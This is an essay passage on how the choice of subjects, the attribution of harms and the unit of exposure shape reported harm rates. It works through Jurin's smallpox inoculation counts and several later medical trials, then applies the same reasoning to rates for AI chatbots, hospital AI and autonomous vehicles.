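# How the Choice of Subjects and the Attribution of Harms Change Reported Harm Rates for AI Systems

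## What a harm rate is, and how Jurin calculated one for smallpox inoculation

A harm rate is the number of harms counted divided by the amount of exposure, meaning the opportunity for those harms to occur. Exposure is measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as people treated, miles driven, or conversations with a chatbot. Companies and researchers publish harm rates for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and readers use them to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. The division is simple, but the result depends on who was exposed, which bad outcomes people blamed on the exposure, and how many of those outcomes were recorded.

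Physicians faced these problems in the 1720s, when they tried to calculate how often smallpox inoculation killed. James Jurin, a physician and mathematician who was secretary of the Royal Society in London, calculated death rates of 1 in 60, 1 in 91 and zero. His numbers are small and he printed most of his evidence, so a reader can still examine each step of the calculation.

### Inoculation and natural smallpox

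Inoculation, which later writers call variolation, meant giving a healthy person smallpox on purpose. Jurin described the method in *An Account of the Success of Inoculating the Small Pox* (1724). The operator soaked lint in matter from the ripe pustules of a young patient with a mild case, made a short cut in both arms, or in one arm and the opposite leg, and left the lint on the cuts for about a day. Fever usually followed on the eighth day and pustules on the ninth. Most patients had a light illness and were then immune, so far as anyone could tell. Natural smallpox, meaning smallpox caught in the ordinary way, killed a far larger share of its patients.

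Inoculation reached London and Boston at almost the same time in 1721, and people immediately fought over it. Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, Yorkshire, thought counting would settle the dispute. In December 1722 he reported to the Royal Society that 636 of 3,405 people with natural smallpox in northern towns had died, compared with none of the sixty or so he had inoculated. Arthur Boylston (2010), writing for the James Lind Library, a collection of articles on the history of testing treatments, credits Nettleton alone with the idea of collecting these death counts. Jurin took up the idea within weeks and read his own paper to the Society on 17 January 1723 (still 1722 by the calendar then in use).

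### One in 91, one in 60, or none

In *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotes-Worth* (1722), Jurin listed everyone he knew of who had inoculated people in England. Nettleton had 61 patients and the surgeon Charles Maitland had 57. The others, each with fewer patients, included apothecaries, country doctors, a clergyman and an unnamed woman at Leicester who had inoculated eight people. Together they had inoculated 182. Opponents of inoculation said that two of these people had died of it, and supporters said that other causes had killed both. Jurin counted both deaths and got a rate of 2 in 182, or 1 in 91. If he had accepted the supporters' explanation, the rate would have been zero.

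For Boston, Jurin relied on Cotton Mather, a minister who had promoted inoculation there. Mather wrote that operators had inoculated nearly 300 people and that 5 or 6 had died, but he blamed the deaths on other diseases and accidents, chiefly smallpox that the patients had already caught naturally. Jurin rejected this explanation too and attributed 5 deaths in 300 to inoculation, a rate of 1 in 60.

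Jurin attributed the higher death rate from inoculation in Boston, about one and a half times England's, to the choice of subjects. The Boston operators inoculated people from one year old to seventy, both weak and strong, including pregnant women and women who had just given birth. He supposed that the epidemic around them had made the operators more adventurous. This is an argument about selection, meaning any process that makes the people exposed differ in risk from those the rate is meant to describe. Jurin concluded that 1 in 60 would die if people were inoculated without regard to health, and 1 in 91 if they were chosen as cautiously as in England, or none if the two disputed deaths there had other causes.

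To support the zero, Jurin cited a Dr le Duc, who had assured him that one old Greek woman in Constantinople had inoculated many thousands of people over forty years without losing one. Jurin mentions no list of her patients. The story is weak on capture, the share of harms recorded in the source used to calculate the rate. Her figure would omit any death she never heard about or preferred not to mention, so her zero is much weaker evidence than Nettleton's zero in 61.

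Jurin supported inoculation but counted disputed deaths against it, which he said he did to avoid dispute. Bird (2018), also in the James Lind Library, takes this to mean that he wanted to leave opponents no ground for questioning the data. Arthur Boylston points out that a rule that counts every death after inoculation also keeps the attending doctors' opinions out of the number. The rule also makes the result an upper limit, at least for the deaths Jurin knew about. An upper limit is enough when the alternative is much worse, as natural smallpox was. In house-to-house surveys from Yorkshire, Chichester and Haverfordwest, 856 of 4,626 people with natural smallpox had died, nearly 1 in 5. If it had killed only 1 in 70, the argument for inoculation would have depended on how two disputed deaths were counted.

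### What would have happened without inoculation

Jurin knew that 1 in 5 was not quite the right figure to compare with 1 in 91, because a person who accepts inoculation normally gets smallpox, while a person who declines may never catch it. The comparison needs a background rate, which is how often the same harm would occur among the same people without the exposure.

Jurin estimated the chance of dying of smallpox from the London Bills of Mortality, the yearly lists of burials by cause. Over 42 years they recorded 65,079 smallpox deaths in 903,798 burials, or 72 per 1,000 (about 1 in 14). But many of those burials were of infants who had died of something else before they could catch smallpox. He therefore subtracted the 386 burials per 1,000 attributed to causes that killed only very young children. That left 72 smallpox deaths among 614 burials, or roughly 2 in 17, for everyone who survived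 the first year or two of life.

Some opponents argued that it was madness to risk inoculation against a disease one might never get. Jurin answered that the 2 in 17 chance of dying of smallpox already accounts for the chance of never catching it. If 7 people in every 17 never catch smallpox, the 2 deaths fall among the other 10, so the disease kills 1 in 5 of the people who get it. Someone who cannot know which group he belongs to has a 10 in 17 chance of catching it and then a 1 in 5 chance of dying, which multiply to 2 in 17. If more people escaped and the number of deaths stayed the same, the chance of catching smallpox would be lower and the chance of dying from it higher, but the product would still be 2 in 17.

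There were three defensible figures for deaths from natural smallpox, 1 in 14, 2 in 17 and 1 in 5, each calculated from a different group of people. None of them resolved the apothecary Isaac Massey's objection that the people who died of natural smallpox were often poorer and sicker than anyone the inoculators would accept.

### The five Boston deaths

Attribution is the decision that a given harm was, or was not, caused by the treatment. Jurin had made that decision for all cases at once. In a postscript to Jurin's letter, Captain John Osborne made it case by case. Osborne had lived in and around Boston through the epidemic and had been inoculated, as had his wife. He knew of at least 280 inoculations, perhaps 20 or 30 more, and of five deaths, each of which he had a reason to discount.

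According to her husband, Mrs Dixwell, who was 40 or 45, recovered from the smallpox and died a little later of the "Hysterick Fits" that had troubled her before. An apothecary's housekeeper came back to town after a maid in the same house had died of smallpox. Her master inoculated her, and pustules covered her on the third day, so Osborne concluded that she had already been infected before the inoculation. John White, about 45, was so infirm that his companions expected him to die soon anyway. His friends hoped that inoculation would cure his illness, but he was too weak to survive it. His sister, Mrs Wells, was about 40 and similarly weak. The last was a servant in a household where eight people were inoculated at once. She lay in a cold upper room with nobody well enough to look after her, and Osborne thought that she died merely from lack of care.

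There is evidence that the housekeeper was already infected when she was inoculated, since pustules normally appeared on the ninth day and she had a full eruption on the third. Mrs Dixwell's death was blamed on a separate illness. To judge that claim, one would want to know how often women with such fits died in an ordinary month, but nobody had that background rate.

By contrast, nothing in Osborne's account suggests that White and Wells died of anything other than inoculated smallpox. Their frailty explains why they were likely to die of it, so excluding them for being frail is again a choice of subjects, even if it is presented as a judgment about attribution. Leaving them out produces a rate for healthier people than the ones Boston inoculated. Bad nursing may well have killed the servant, but she needed nursing because the inoculation had made her ill.

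Excluding the housekeeper's death lowers the Boston rate from 1 in 60 to 1 in 75. Excluding Mrs Dixwell's as well lowers it to 1 in 100, and accepting all of Osborne's reasons for excluding deaths lowers it to zero. Writers still discount deaths this way. American Heritage's *1721 Two Hundred Seventy-Five Years Ago* reports six deaths among 287 patients and adds that at least four of the six already had the infection. Osborne's details support prior infection in one of the five deaths he lists.

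### Letting the reader strike off deaths

By 1724 Jurin had far more cases and had improved his method. He listed 474 inoculations to the end of 1723, of which 440 had produced smallpox, and nine deaths that either side had suspected the operation of causing. Nine deaths in 440 cases is a rate of 1 in 49. He then printed an account of each death, mostly from the person who had performed the inoculation, and a table showing how the rate would change as a reader excluded deaths.

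| Deaths a reader excludes | Resulting rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 49 |
| One | 1 in 55 |
| Three | 1 in 73 |
| Five | 1 in 110 |
| Eight | 1 in 440 |

He also listed the arguments that supporters would use to reach the figure in the bottom row. Three of the dead had been unhealthy beforehand. One, Francis Bacon, aged 17, had died of a fever about three months after the second of two inoculations that had no effect. Others had recovered from the smallpox and died of something else.

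That last argument has some merit. When a survivor of natural smallpox died weeks later of an illness the disease had set off, the Bills listed the death under the later illness, so late deaths had to be counted in both groups or in neither. Jurin was asking for a case definition, a written rule for which events count as the harm being measured, and for the same rule to apply to both groups. He counted only deaths for a similar reason. Boils and other lesser injuries followed natural smallpox too, and he saw no practical way to collect reports of them all. Supporters did not apply the rule evenly, though. The one death they were willing to leave on the list was that of Miss Brailsford, aged two, whose doctor attributed it to a "Worm Fever" after the pustules had gone. By their own argument, her death should have been removed as well.

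Bacon is counted among the nine deaths but not among the 440 people, because inoculation never gave him smallpox. This is an error, since the numerator of a rate should include only people who are also in the denominator. Leaving him out gives eight deaths in 440, or 1 in 55, while counting all 474 people inoculated gives nine in 474, or 1 in 53. The error therefore makes little difference here, but it can matter much more when the two numbers come from different sources.

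### Does the selection story hold up?

The difference Jurin explained, between 2 deaths in 182 patients in England and 5 in 300 in Boston, may have been due to chance. The Boston risk divided by the English risk (the relative risk) is 1.5, but with so few deaths the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7. Inoculation in Boston could have been anywhere from about a third as dangerous as in England to nearly eight times as dangerous. If it had been equally risky in both places, and the seven deaths had fallen at random among the 482 patients, a split at least as unlikely as this one would occur about seven times in ten. Nettleton's record of 61 patients without a death has the same weakness, since a true risk of 1 in 50 would produce such a run nearly three times in ten.

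The gap closed as more data became available. In 1726 Zabdiel Boylston, the doctor who had begun the Boston inoculations, published his results in London, and Jurin published his accumulated English results. Boylston and Williams (2008), also in the James Lind Library, compare the two sets of results. In Boston, 6 of 282 people died, and in England, 13 of 624 did, a rate of 2.1% in both places. The relative risk is 1.02, with a range of 0.4 to 2.6.

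What had moved was mainly the English figure.

| English cases up to | Smallpox by inoculation | Suspected deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1722 | 182 | 2 | 1 in 91 |
| End of 1723 | 440 | 9 | 1 in 49 |
| End of 1725 | 624 | 13 | 1 in 48 |
| End of 1726 | 724 | 14 | 1 in 52 |
| End of 1728 | 845 | 17 | 1 in 50 |

The 1726 total comes from David Spadafora. The last row comes from Huth (2005), a James Lind Library article that reports the final tally by Jurin's successor, John Gaspar Scheuchzer. Huth gives a lower count for Jurin's 1726 pamphlet, 10 deaths among 481. The 13 in 624 is probably the better figure for the end of 1725, because adding the next year's 1 death in 100 gives the 14 in 724 that Spadafora reports.

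Jurin's early count for England left out a death, which made inoculation there look safer than it was. Three of the nine cases in the 1724 account date from the spring of 1722: William Spencer, aged three; Miss Rigby, aged eighteen months; and a nineteen-year-old servant of Lord Bathurst. All three had died months before Jurin read the letter in which he counted two deaths. He did not name the two, so we can't tell which death he left out. It may have been Miss Rigby's, which came about eight weeks after the operation. With the third death included, the English rate for 1722 is 3 in 182, or 1 in 61. This is the same as Boston's rate, so there is no gap for a difference in the choice of subjects to explain.

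This does not mean that frail patients did as well as strong ones. The later interval is still consistent with a Boston risk two and a half times the English one, and totals can be equal because differences cancel out. For example, seven of the nine English dead were under ten, while three of Osborne's five were around forty. The English operators had also been less selective than Jurin believed. Claudius Amyand, the king's surgeon, wrote that he would hardly have ventured to inoculate one girl who died if he had known of her recent illnesses.

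Jurin could not show that poor health raised the risk, because he knew how many unhealthy people had died after inoculation but not how many had survived. When supporters removed three sickly patients from the nine deaths and reported a rate of 1 in 73 for healthy people, they left the sickly survivors in the total of 440. A Salisbury physician, for example, remarked that the four brothers of one girl who died were also poor subjects for the operation, and all four recovered. It is reasonable to suspect that the selection of patients affected the 1722 figures, but the figures do not include the data needed to show it.

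### From the true rate to the reported one

The steps that separated Jurin's figures from the real danger of inoculation can be written as a multiplication:

reported rate = rate among those exposed × share attributed × share captured

The first term is the number of harms the exposure actually caused, divided by the amount of exposure. The share attributed is the fraction of those harms that someone attributed to the exposure. Strictly, the share captured is the fraction of the attributed harms that reached the source.

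If inoculation caused all three of the spring deaths in England in 1722, the rate among those exposed was 3 in 182. Jurin attributed every death in his records to inoculation, so the share attributed was 1. He had recorded two of the three deaths, so the share captured was two thirds and the reported rate was 2 in 182. A supporter of inoculation would have set the share attributed at zero, which would have made the reported rate zero whatever the other two terms were. Partial losses compound. If observers recognise half of the harms, and half of those reach the record, the reported rate is a quarter of the true one. Readers can't tell from the reported rate alone which term lowered it.

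The choice of subjects affects the first term. Even if an investigator finds every missing death and settles every dispute about cause, the resulting rate describes the people who were exposed and may not apply to anyone else. The relation also covers only harms that the exposure caused. Deaths mistakenly attributed to it, as Mrs Dixwell's may have been, raise the reported rate further.

Calculating a harm rate also requires knowing the exposure, here the number of people inoculated, and Jurin could not be sure of it. One of his correspondents, Edward Edlin, complained that people talked about every inoculation that went wrong, while many successful ones lay "buryed in silence", as Bird quotes him. Leaving out successes makes the denominator too small and the rate too high, just as leaving out deaths makes the rate too low. To get complete records, Jurin ended his 1724 account with an advertisement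 asking everyone who inoculated to keep a register of each patient's name and age, the place, the manner of the operation, the days of sickening and eruption, and the outcome. It asked them to send him the results early in the new year, covering every patient from the beginning.

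## Check who was exposed: evidence from medical trials and records

Even if complete registers had shown Jurin how many inoculated patients died, he wouldn't have known whether he could fairly compare them with people who caught smallpox naturally. Isaac Massey, an opponent of inoculation and apothecary to Christ's Hospital, a London school, argued in *A short and plain account of inoculation* (1723) that Jurin could not. In a letter to Jurin dated 26 March 1723, which he attached to the pamphlet's second edition, Massey wrote that a fair comparison needs patients whose circumstances are "as near as may be on a Par".

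Massey objected that the inoculated were healthy and well nursed, while the deaths in the Bills of Mortality included paupers and people who were already ill. The poor could seldom pay for inoculation, and, in Spadafora's summary of the argument, inoculators turned away people they thought unfit. Jurin's own advice supports Massey. In 1724 he told readers to inoculate only people "of a good Habit of Body", free of any disease that a physician could see or suspect. Following this advice kept sick people out of the inoculated group, while those who caught smallpox naturally could still include them.

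Massey's objection combines two differences. The natural patients were frailer to begin with, which is selection, and they had worse nursing once they fell ill.

### Massey's 1 in 42

Huth reprints the central passage of the letter in the James Lind Library. Massey started from Jurin's 2 deaths in 17, or roughly 1 in 9. He believed that more than half of the dead were "of the helpless Sort", so he halved the deaths and got 1 in 18. He then asserted that "not above One in Forty" would die with the same care as the inoculated. Spadafora gives Massey's figure as 1 in 42 and converts it to 2.6%, although 1 in 42 is 2.4%. The difference between 40 and 42 hardly affects the comparison with inoculation.

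The table shows how many times as deadly natural smallpox was as inoculation, using Jurin's early inoculation death rate and the later total of 14 deaths in 724.

| Deaths among natural cases | Against 1 in 91 | Against 14 in 724 |
|---|---|---|
| Jurin's 2 in 11 | 16.5 times | 9.4 times |
| Massey's 1 in 18 | 5.1 times | 2.9 times |
| Massey's 1 in 42 | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |

An advantage of 1.2 times is too small to rely on, because with only 14 deaths, the true risk of inoculation could have been anywhere from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 31, a range that includes 1 in 42. If 10 people in 17 catch smallpox, as in Jurin's illustration, and 1 in 42 of those die, a person who declined inoculation had a 1 in 71 chance of dying of smallpox. That is lower than the 1 in 52 who died after inoculation, so a parent had good reason to refuse if they believed Massey.

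That passage gives little reason to believe Massey. He wrote that an enquiry would show that more than half of the dead were helpless, but he reported no enquiry. When he halved the figure, he also made the same mistake as the supporters did in their sums for healthy patients, because he removed the helpless people who died but left those who survived in the total. If 1 in 3 of the helpless died, removing both groups gives a death rate of 1 in 15 for everyone else.

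No count supports the step from 1 in 18 to 1 in 40. For it to be right, either better care would have had to prevent more than half of the deaths among people who were not helpless, or the helpless would have had to make up nearly four fifths of the dead. Jurin also had the house-to-house surveys, which didn't depend on the Bills, and halving the deaths in those lowers the death rate only to 1 in 11.

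Massey was right about the comparison, though his correction was mostly a guess. He later made a better estimate. According to Spadafora, he used records of the Christ's Hospital children and his private patients to put the death rate from natural smallpox at about 1 in 40 for people aged 5 to 18. These patients had decent care, but they were also all of school age, and age affects the death rate.

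### An overall rate is a weighted average

Any group of people can be divided into subgroups, such as young and old or healthy and sick. The overall harm rate is the average of the subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the people exposed:

overall rate = (share in subgroup 1 × rate in subgroup 1) + (share in subgroup 2 × rate in subgroup 2) + ...

The shares add up to 1, so an overall rate can change because the treatment became more dangerous for some people, or because the mix of people changed while the danger to each group stayed the same.

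Jurin's 1724 table of patients by age is a good example. The figures below leave out Francis Bacon, who died without getting smallpox from his inoculations, and two people of unknown age.

| Age | Smallpox by inoculation | Suspected deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 125 | 5 | 4.0% |
| 5 and over | 313 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Both | 438 | 8 | 1.8% |

Children under five made up 28.5% of the patients and everyone else 71.5%. Weighting 4.0% and 1.0% by those shares gives 1.8%, or 1 in 55. If half the patients had been under five, the same two rates would have produced 1 in 40. If only a tenth had been, they would have produced 1 in 79. An operator could have halved his death rate without any improvement in technique, just by taking fewer toddlers. (The age rates themselves are shaky. With so few deaths, the risk to the youngest could have been about the same as the risk to everyone else,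 or seventeen times as high.)

One remedy is stratification, which compares like subgroups instead of overall rates. Massey's school-age figure of 1 in 40 looks only slightly worse than the 1 in 52 for all inoculated patients, but the 1 in 52 includes the toddlers. In Jurin's table, three of the 263 inoculated patients aged from 5 up to 20 died, or 1 in 88, again leaving out Bacon. Compared at similar ages, natural smallpox was about twice as deadly as inoculation even on Massey's own numbers, though the inoculation rate is based on only three deaths.

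Standardisation combines the subgroup rates into one average for each side. The investigator chooses one set of subgroup shares, weights both averages by it, and compares them. In 1759, Benjamin Franklin published figures from a Boston outbreak a few years earlier. Huth reproduces them, and they allow this calculation.

| Patients | Natural smallpox, deaths | Inoculation, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| White | 452 of 5,059 (8.9%) | 23 of 1,974 (1.2%) |
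| Black | 62 of 485 (12.8%) | 7 of 139 (5.0%) |
| All | 514 of 5,544 (9.3%) | 30 of 2,113 (1.4%) |

Black patients were 9% of the natural cases and 7% of the inoculated. Adjusting the inoculated group to match the racial mix of the natural cases raises its death rate from 1.4% to 1.5% and reduces the advantage of inoculation from 6.5 times to 6.2 times. The correction is small because the two groups already had similar mixes.

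Stratifying the same numbers by race shows that natural smallpox was nearly eight times as deadly as inoculation for white patients but only two and a half times as deadly for black patients. A standardised average would have hidden this difference. The counts don't explain it, because race in Boston at the time was associated with enslavement, housing and nursing, and Franklin's figures do not separate these. Stratification and standardisation can correct only for recorded differences.

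### Watson's attempt at equal groups

The alternative is to make the groups alike before the treatment starts. William Watson, physician to London's Foundling Hospital, tried this in 1767. The hospital took in abandoned children and inoculated all who were not yet immune. Watson wanted to know whether mercury, which fashionable physicians gave to prepare patients for inoculation, did any good.

In the James Lind Library, Arthur Boylston describes three experiments by Watson. Watson chose children of similar ages who ate the same food, wore similar clothes, played in the same fields and slept in the same dormitories. Within each experiment, he inoculated them at the same time with the same matter. Few inoculated children died by that time, so he had attendants count the pocks on each child, which doctors knew was a good guide to the danger of a case.

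In the first experiment ten children took mercury with a laxative, ten took a mild laxative of senna and rose syrup, and eleven took nothing. The average numbers of pocks were 7.2, 5.7 and 26.2. The medicines' apparent benefit came mostly from one untreated boy who had 200 pocks; the other ten untreated children averaged about 9. In the second experiment the untreated children had the lowest average. The seven without medicine averaged 17.9 pocks, the eight on the mild laxative averaged 26.9, and the eight on mercury averaged 72 because one of them had 440. Watson had no way to allow for such extreme cases. Boylston reanalysed the counts with a test that allows for them, and found no statistically significant difference between any of the preparations and no medicine, or between the sources of the matter.

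Watson's groups were far more alike than Jurin's, but they still differed. The treated groups were half boys and half girls, while all eleven untreated children in the first experiment and six of the seven in the second were boys. He also compared sources of matter across experiments done on different days. Watson controlled for the differences he had thought of by giving the children the same diet and lodging, but he could not control for any others this way.

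Random allocation deals with both kinds. If chance alone decides who gets which treatment, frail and strong patients are equally likely to land in either group, whether or not anyone can tell them apart. Huth writes that this finally settled Massey's problem in the second half of the twentieth century. But it balances the groups only on average. In a group of ten, a single child with 200 pocks will still distort the result.

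### When doctors chose the infants

New York's trial of BCG, a vaccine against tuberculosis, shows how much results can depend on who chooses which subjects are treated. *Results of BCG vaccination in New York City* (Levine and Sackett, 1946) covers infants from families with tuberculosis. From 1927 to 1932, doctors chose which children to vaccinate and which to keep as controls. From 1933 to 1944, a central office assigned alternate children to vaccination. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill later used the trial as a warning in his textbook *Principles of Medical Statistics*.

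| How children entered the groups | Vaccinated, tuberculosis deaths | Controls, tuberculosis deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors chose | 3 of 445 (0.67%) | 18 of 545 (3.30%) |
| Alternate children | 8 of 566 (1.41%) | 8 of 528 (1.52%) |

When doctors chose which children to vaccinate, the vaccinated children died of tuberculosis at a fifth of the rate of the controls. This advantage almost disappeared once the doctors no longer chose. They had tended to vaccinate the children of cooperative parents. While the doctors were choosing, visiting nurses rated 43% of the vaccinated children's parents as cooperative, compared with 24% of the controls' parents. Afterward, the figures were 40% and 34%. Parents who brought a child back to the clinic probably also did more to keep the child away from an infectious relative.

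The comparison rests on few deaths, so it is less conclusive than its fame suggests. In the second period, the vaccine could have cut deaths by nearly two thirds or more than doubled them. If its real effect had been the same in both periods, chance would still produce a change at least this large about one time in eighteen. But between the periods, the death rate doubled among vaccinated children and halved among the controls. A fairer division of the children would have moved the rates in opposite directions like this, whereas a general decline in tuberculosis would have lowered both.

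Alternate allocation is also weaker than random allocation because anyone who knows the order can predict the next child's group. A doctor who wants a child in the other group can delay enrolling that child by one turn. Running the list from a central office makes this harder.

Researchers still disagree about how much selection inflates BCG's apparent benefits. *Association of BCG, DTP, and measles containing vaccines with childhood mortality*, a systematic review, compared deaths from all causes among vaccinated and unvaccinated children. In five clinical trials, vaccinated children died at 0.70 times the rate of unvaccinated children (95% interval 0.49 to 1.01). In nine observational studies, where researchers did not assign the vaccine, they died at 0.47 times the rate (0.32 to 0.69). The reviewers judged all nine observational studies to be at high risk of bias.

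Selection may plausibly explain part of the gap between the observational and trial results, since, as *Non-specific effects of BCG and DTP vaccination on infant mortality* points out, children who are unlikely to get vaccinated are often already at risk because of poor health. However, the two trials that the reviewers trusted most, both in low birthweight babies, gave 0.52, which is close to the observational result. The other trials included studies of Native American children in the 1930s and 1940s, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the children studied.

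A study in Recife, Brazil, gives cleaner evidence because its results could be checked against a randomised trial. *Selection bias* examined a second dose of BCG with a case-control design, which compares how many people with the disease (cases) and without it (controls) had the vaccine. The vaccine appeared more protective when the controls were people attending a health unit than when they came from the cases' neighbourhoods. Only the neighbourhood controls gave an estimate consistent with the randomised trial.

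People who attend a clinic are more likely to be vaccinated than the population that produced the cases, so using them as the comparison group overestimates how common vaccination is in that population. The overestimate remained after the researchers adjusted for social and biological differences and for contact with tuberculosis. Statistical adjustment may therefore not correct for a badly chosen comparison group.

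### When the volunteers are at higher risk

In the examples so far, the people who got the treatment were already at lower risk, which makes a treatment look better than it is. Selection can also make a treatment look worse than it is, when the people who get it are at higher risk. The clearest example is the 1954 US field trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which used one design in some areas and a second design in others. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan led the evaluation and reported the results in 1955.

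In some areas, health workers offered the vaccine to second-grade children and used all first- and third-graders as controls. In others, children whose parents consented received either the vaccine or a placebo at random, and neither the families nor the diagnosing doctors knew which. Francis's team also counted polio cases among children whose parents had not consented.

| Design and group | Children | Polio cases per 100,000 |
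|---|---|---|
| Random: vaccine | 200,745 | 28 |
| Random: inactive injection | 201,229 | 71 |
| Random: did not take part | 338,778 | 46 |
| By grade: vaccinated second-graders | 221,998 | 25 |
| By grade: first- and third-graders | 725,173 | 54 |
| By grade: second-graders who did not take part | 123,605 | 44 |

The polio rate was 71 among the children who had the inactive injection and 46 among those who stayed out, though neither group had any protection from the vaccine. Better-off parents were more likely to volunteer their children, and polio, unusually, was worse where hygiene was better. Children in crowded homes tended to be exposed to the virus in infancy, while antibodies from their mothers still protected them, and children in better-off homes were exposed later, without that protection.

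Comparing vaccinated children with children who stayed out of the trial would have suggested that the vaccine prevented 39% of cases. The random comparison shows that it prevented 60%. The comparison by grade gives a figure in between, 53%, because the first- and third-graders included children whose parents would have refused.

The weighted average can correct most of that error. About 64% of the second-graders in the grade-based areas had the vaccine and 36% stayed out. If the first- and third-graders had the same mix of families, their overall rate of 54 is 36% of 44 plus 64% of the unknown rate among would-be volunteers, so that unknown rate is about 60 per 100,000. Compared with 60, the vaccinated children's rate of 25 means that the vaccine prevented 58% of cases, very close to the randomized result. The correction was possible because Francis's team had counted the children who stayed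 out. Without those counts, nobody could have known the size or even the direction of the bias.

Volunteers were also atypical in the areas that used random allocation, where they made up 54% of the children in the three groups. If nobody had received the vaccine, the weighted average rate across all three groups would have been about 60 cases per 100,000. Using the rate among unvaccinated volunteers, 71 per 100,000, for all the children would have overstated that average by about a fifth. The trial tested whether the vaccine worked in the children who took part, but estimating a rate for a whole town requires accounting for the town's own mix of families.

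### Patients who took their placebo

Selection can re-enter a properly randomised trial if the analyst later divides patients by what they did. The Coronary Drug Project was an American trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. A 1980 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* divided the men who received clofibrate, one of the drugs, by how much of it they had taken. Of the 708 men who took at least 80% of their capsules, 15% died within five years, compared with 25% of the 357 who took less.

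The group ran the same analysis on the men who had received a placebo and found an even bigger difference. Among the 1,813 men who took their placebo reliably, 15% died, against 28% of the 882 who did not. The clofibrate result is therefore weaker evidence that the drug saved lives than it looks by itself.

The placebo capsules contained nothing that could have saved these men. Those who took them reliably may have smoked less, eaten better or followed other medical advice more closely. A failing heart probably also made some men feel too sick to keep taking their capsules. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, more than most studies measure, and the gap only narrowed to about 16% against 26%.

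The standard remedy is to count every patient in the group he was randomly assigned to, whatever he went on to take. By this count, 20.0% of the 1,103 men assigned to clofibrate died within five years, compared with 20.9% of the 2,789 assigned to placebo, so there was no clear benefit. This comparison estimates the effect of prescribing the drug. If a drug works and some patients skip it, that effect is smaller than the effect of taking it. Analysts have good reasons to want the effect of taking the drug, but they can't get it by keeping only the patients who followed instructions, because that group is partly self-selected for good health.

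## Choose the unit of exposure and the comparison group for an AI system

In the Coronary Drug Project, the obvious unit of exposure was one man followed for five years. AI systems rarely have such an obvious unit; a chatbot's maker, for example, can count users, conversations or replies, and each count gives a different rate for the same harms.

Suppose two chatbots each have a million monthly users. People ask the first an occasional question and treat the second as a companion.

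| | Occasional chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations per user | 2 | 20 |
| Harms | 40 | 100 |
| Harms per 100,000 users | 4 | 10 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 2 | 0.5 |

The companion's harm rate is two and a half times the comparison system's per user, but a quarter of it per conversation. Both figures are correct. A parent deciding whether to let a child open an account needs the rate per user, because the child will probably talk to the companion often, as its other users do. An engineer looking for faults in the software learns more from the rate per conversation.

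A rate per user also needs a time period. OpenAI publishes some figures as percentages of weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.1% of users are harmed each week, the yearly figure is 0.1% when the same people are harmed every week, but about 5% when different people are harmed each week.

### Units for AI in hospitals

Hospitals use AI to diagnose, to flag patients at risk and to recommend treatment. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) discusses three possible units of exposure for these systems but gives no numbers, so the figures here are hypothetical. A hospital has ten harms in 1,000 patient stays. In each stay, the software produces 300 outputs and clinicians respond to four recommendations.

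| Unit | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 300,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Patient encounter | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

A model output is anything the software generates, including risk scores that no clinician sees. Counting harms per output suits a supplier checking two versions of the same software for faults. It is a poor way to tell the public how safe the product is, because a supplier could cut the rate to a third by recalculating every score three times as often. Santoro adds that hospital computer systems don't keep the records needed to trace a patient's outcome to one output.

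Counting AI-assisted decisions, meaning recommendations that a clinician responds to, suits a hospital that wants to know how well its staff and software work together. Most electronic health records don't flag these decisions, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Even with better logging, if the software fails to warn anyone about a worsening infection, there is no recommendation to respond to. The harm may then enter the numerator without a matching decision in the denominator, as happened with Francis Bacon's death in Jurin's count.

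One possible unit of exposure is a patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way. Hospitals can estimate the number of these encounters from existing data, but an encounter where the software did something trivial counts as much as one where it led to the diagnosis. The unit is still useful for comparisons because patients treated without AI also have encounters, but no model outputs to count. Santoro points out that without a controlled comparison with unassisted care, even a perfectly measured harm rate cannot show that AI caused the harms.

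### Deaths per bed

In the 1860s, hospital doctors argued over which unit to use in calculating death rates. The 1863 edition of Florence Nightingale's book on hospitals included a table by William Farr, the statistician at England's General Register Office. The table gave a mortality of 90.84% for 24 London hospitals and 39% for a group of county hospitals. Farr had divided the 3,828 deaths in the London hospitals in 1861 by the 4,214 patients who were in them on one day that April.

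A reader could easily think that nine in ten patients died. But many patients passed through each bed in a year, and Farr's denominator counted only one of them. The two rates are related like this:

deaths per occupied bed per year = deaths per admission × (365 ÷ average stay in days)

If patients stayed an average of 40 days, about nine would use each bed in a year, and a death rate of 91% per bed would mean that 10% of patients died. If another hospital also lost 10% of its patients but kept them for an average of 20 days, its rate per bed would be 182%, so it would look twice as deadly only because its patients left sooner.

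The critics included John Bristowe and Timothy Holmes, two London hospital doctors who surveyed the country's hospitals for the government. They objected that the figures ignored how many patients a hospital treated and how ill those patients were. Farr defended his method, which is a legitimate way to measure how fast people die while in hospital. Modern researchers use the same kind of rate when they report deaths per person-year. The mistake was to present the rate as a percentage next to the word "mortality", and to use it to compare hospitals whose patients stayed for different lengths of time.

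Deaths per admission can mislead as well. Nightingale had complained that some hospitals discharged incurable patients, who then died in another hospital within a day or two. The first hospital's rate included the admission but not the death, which was counted at the second hospital. Neither unit of exposure could show whether London's hospitals were more dangerous or had sicker patients.

The same problem can arise with an app. If a company divides a year's harms by the number of people who use the app on a typical day, it will get a much higher figure than if it divides by everyone who used the app that year.

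### Does knowing the mileage solve the problem?

Santoro calls autonomous vehicles the one AI field where the denominator problem "largely does not exist". He says regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies, because crashes are visible and cars record their miles.

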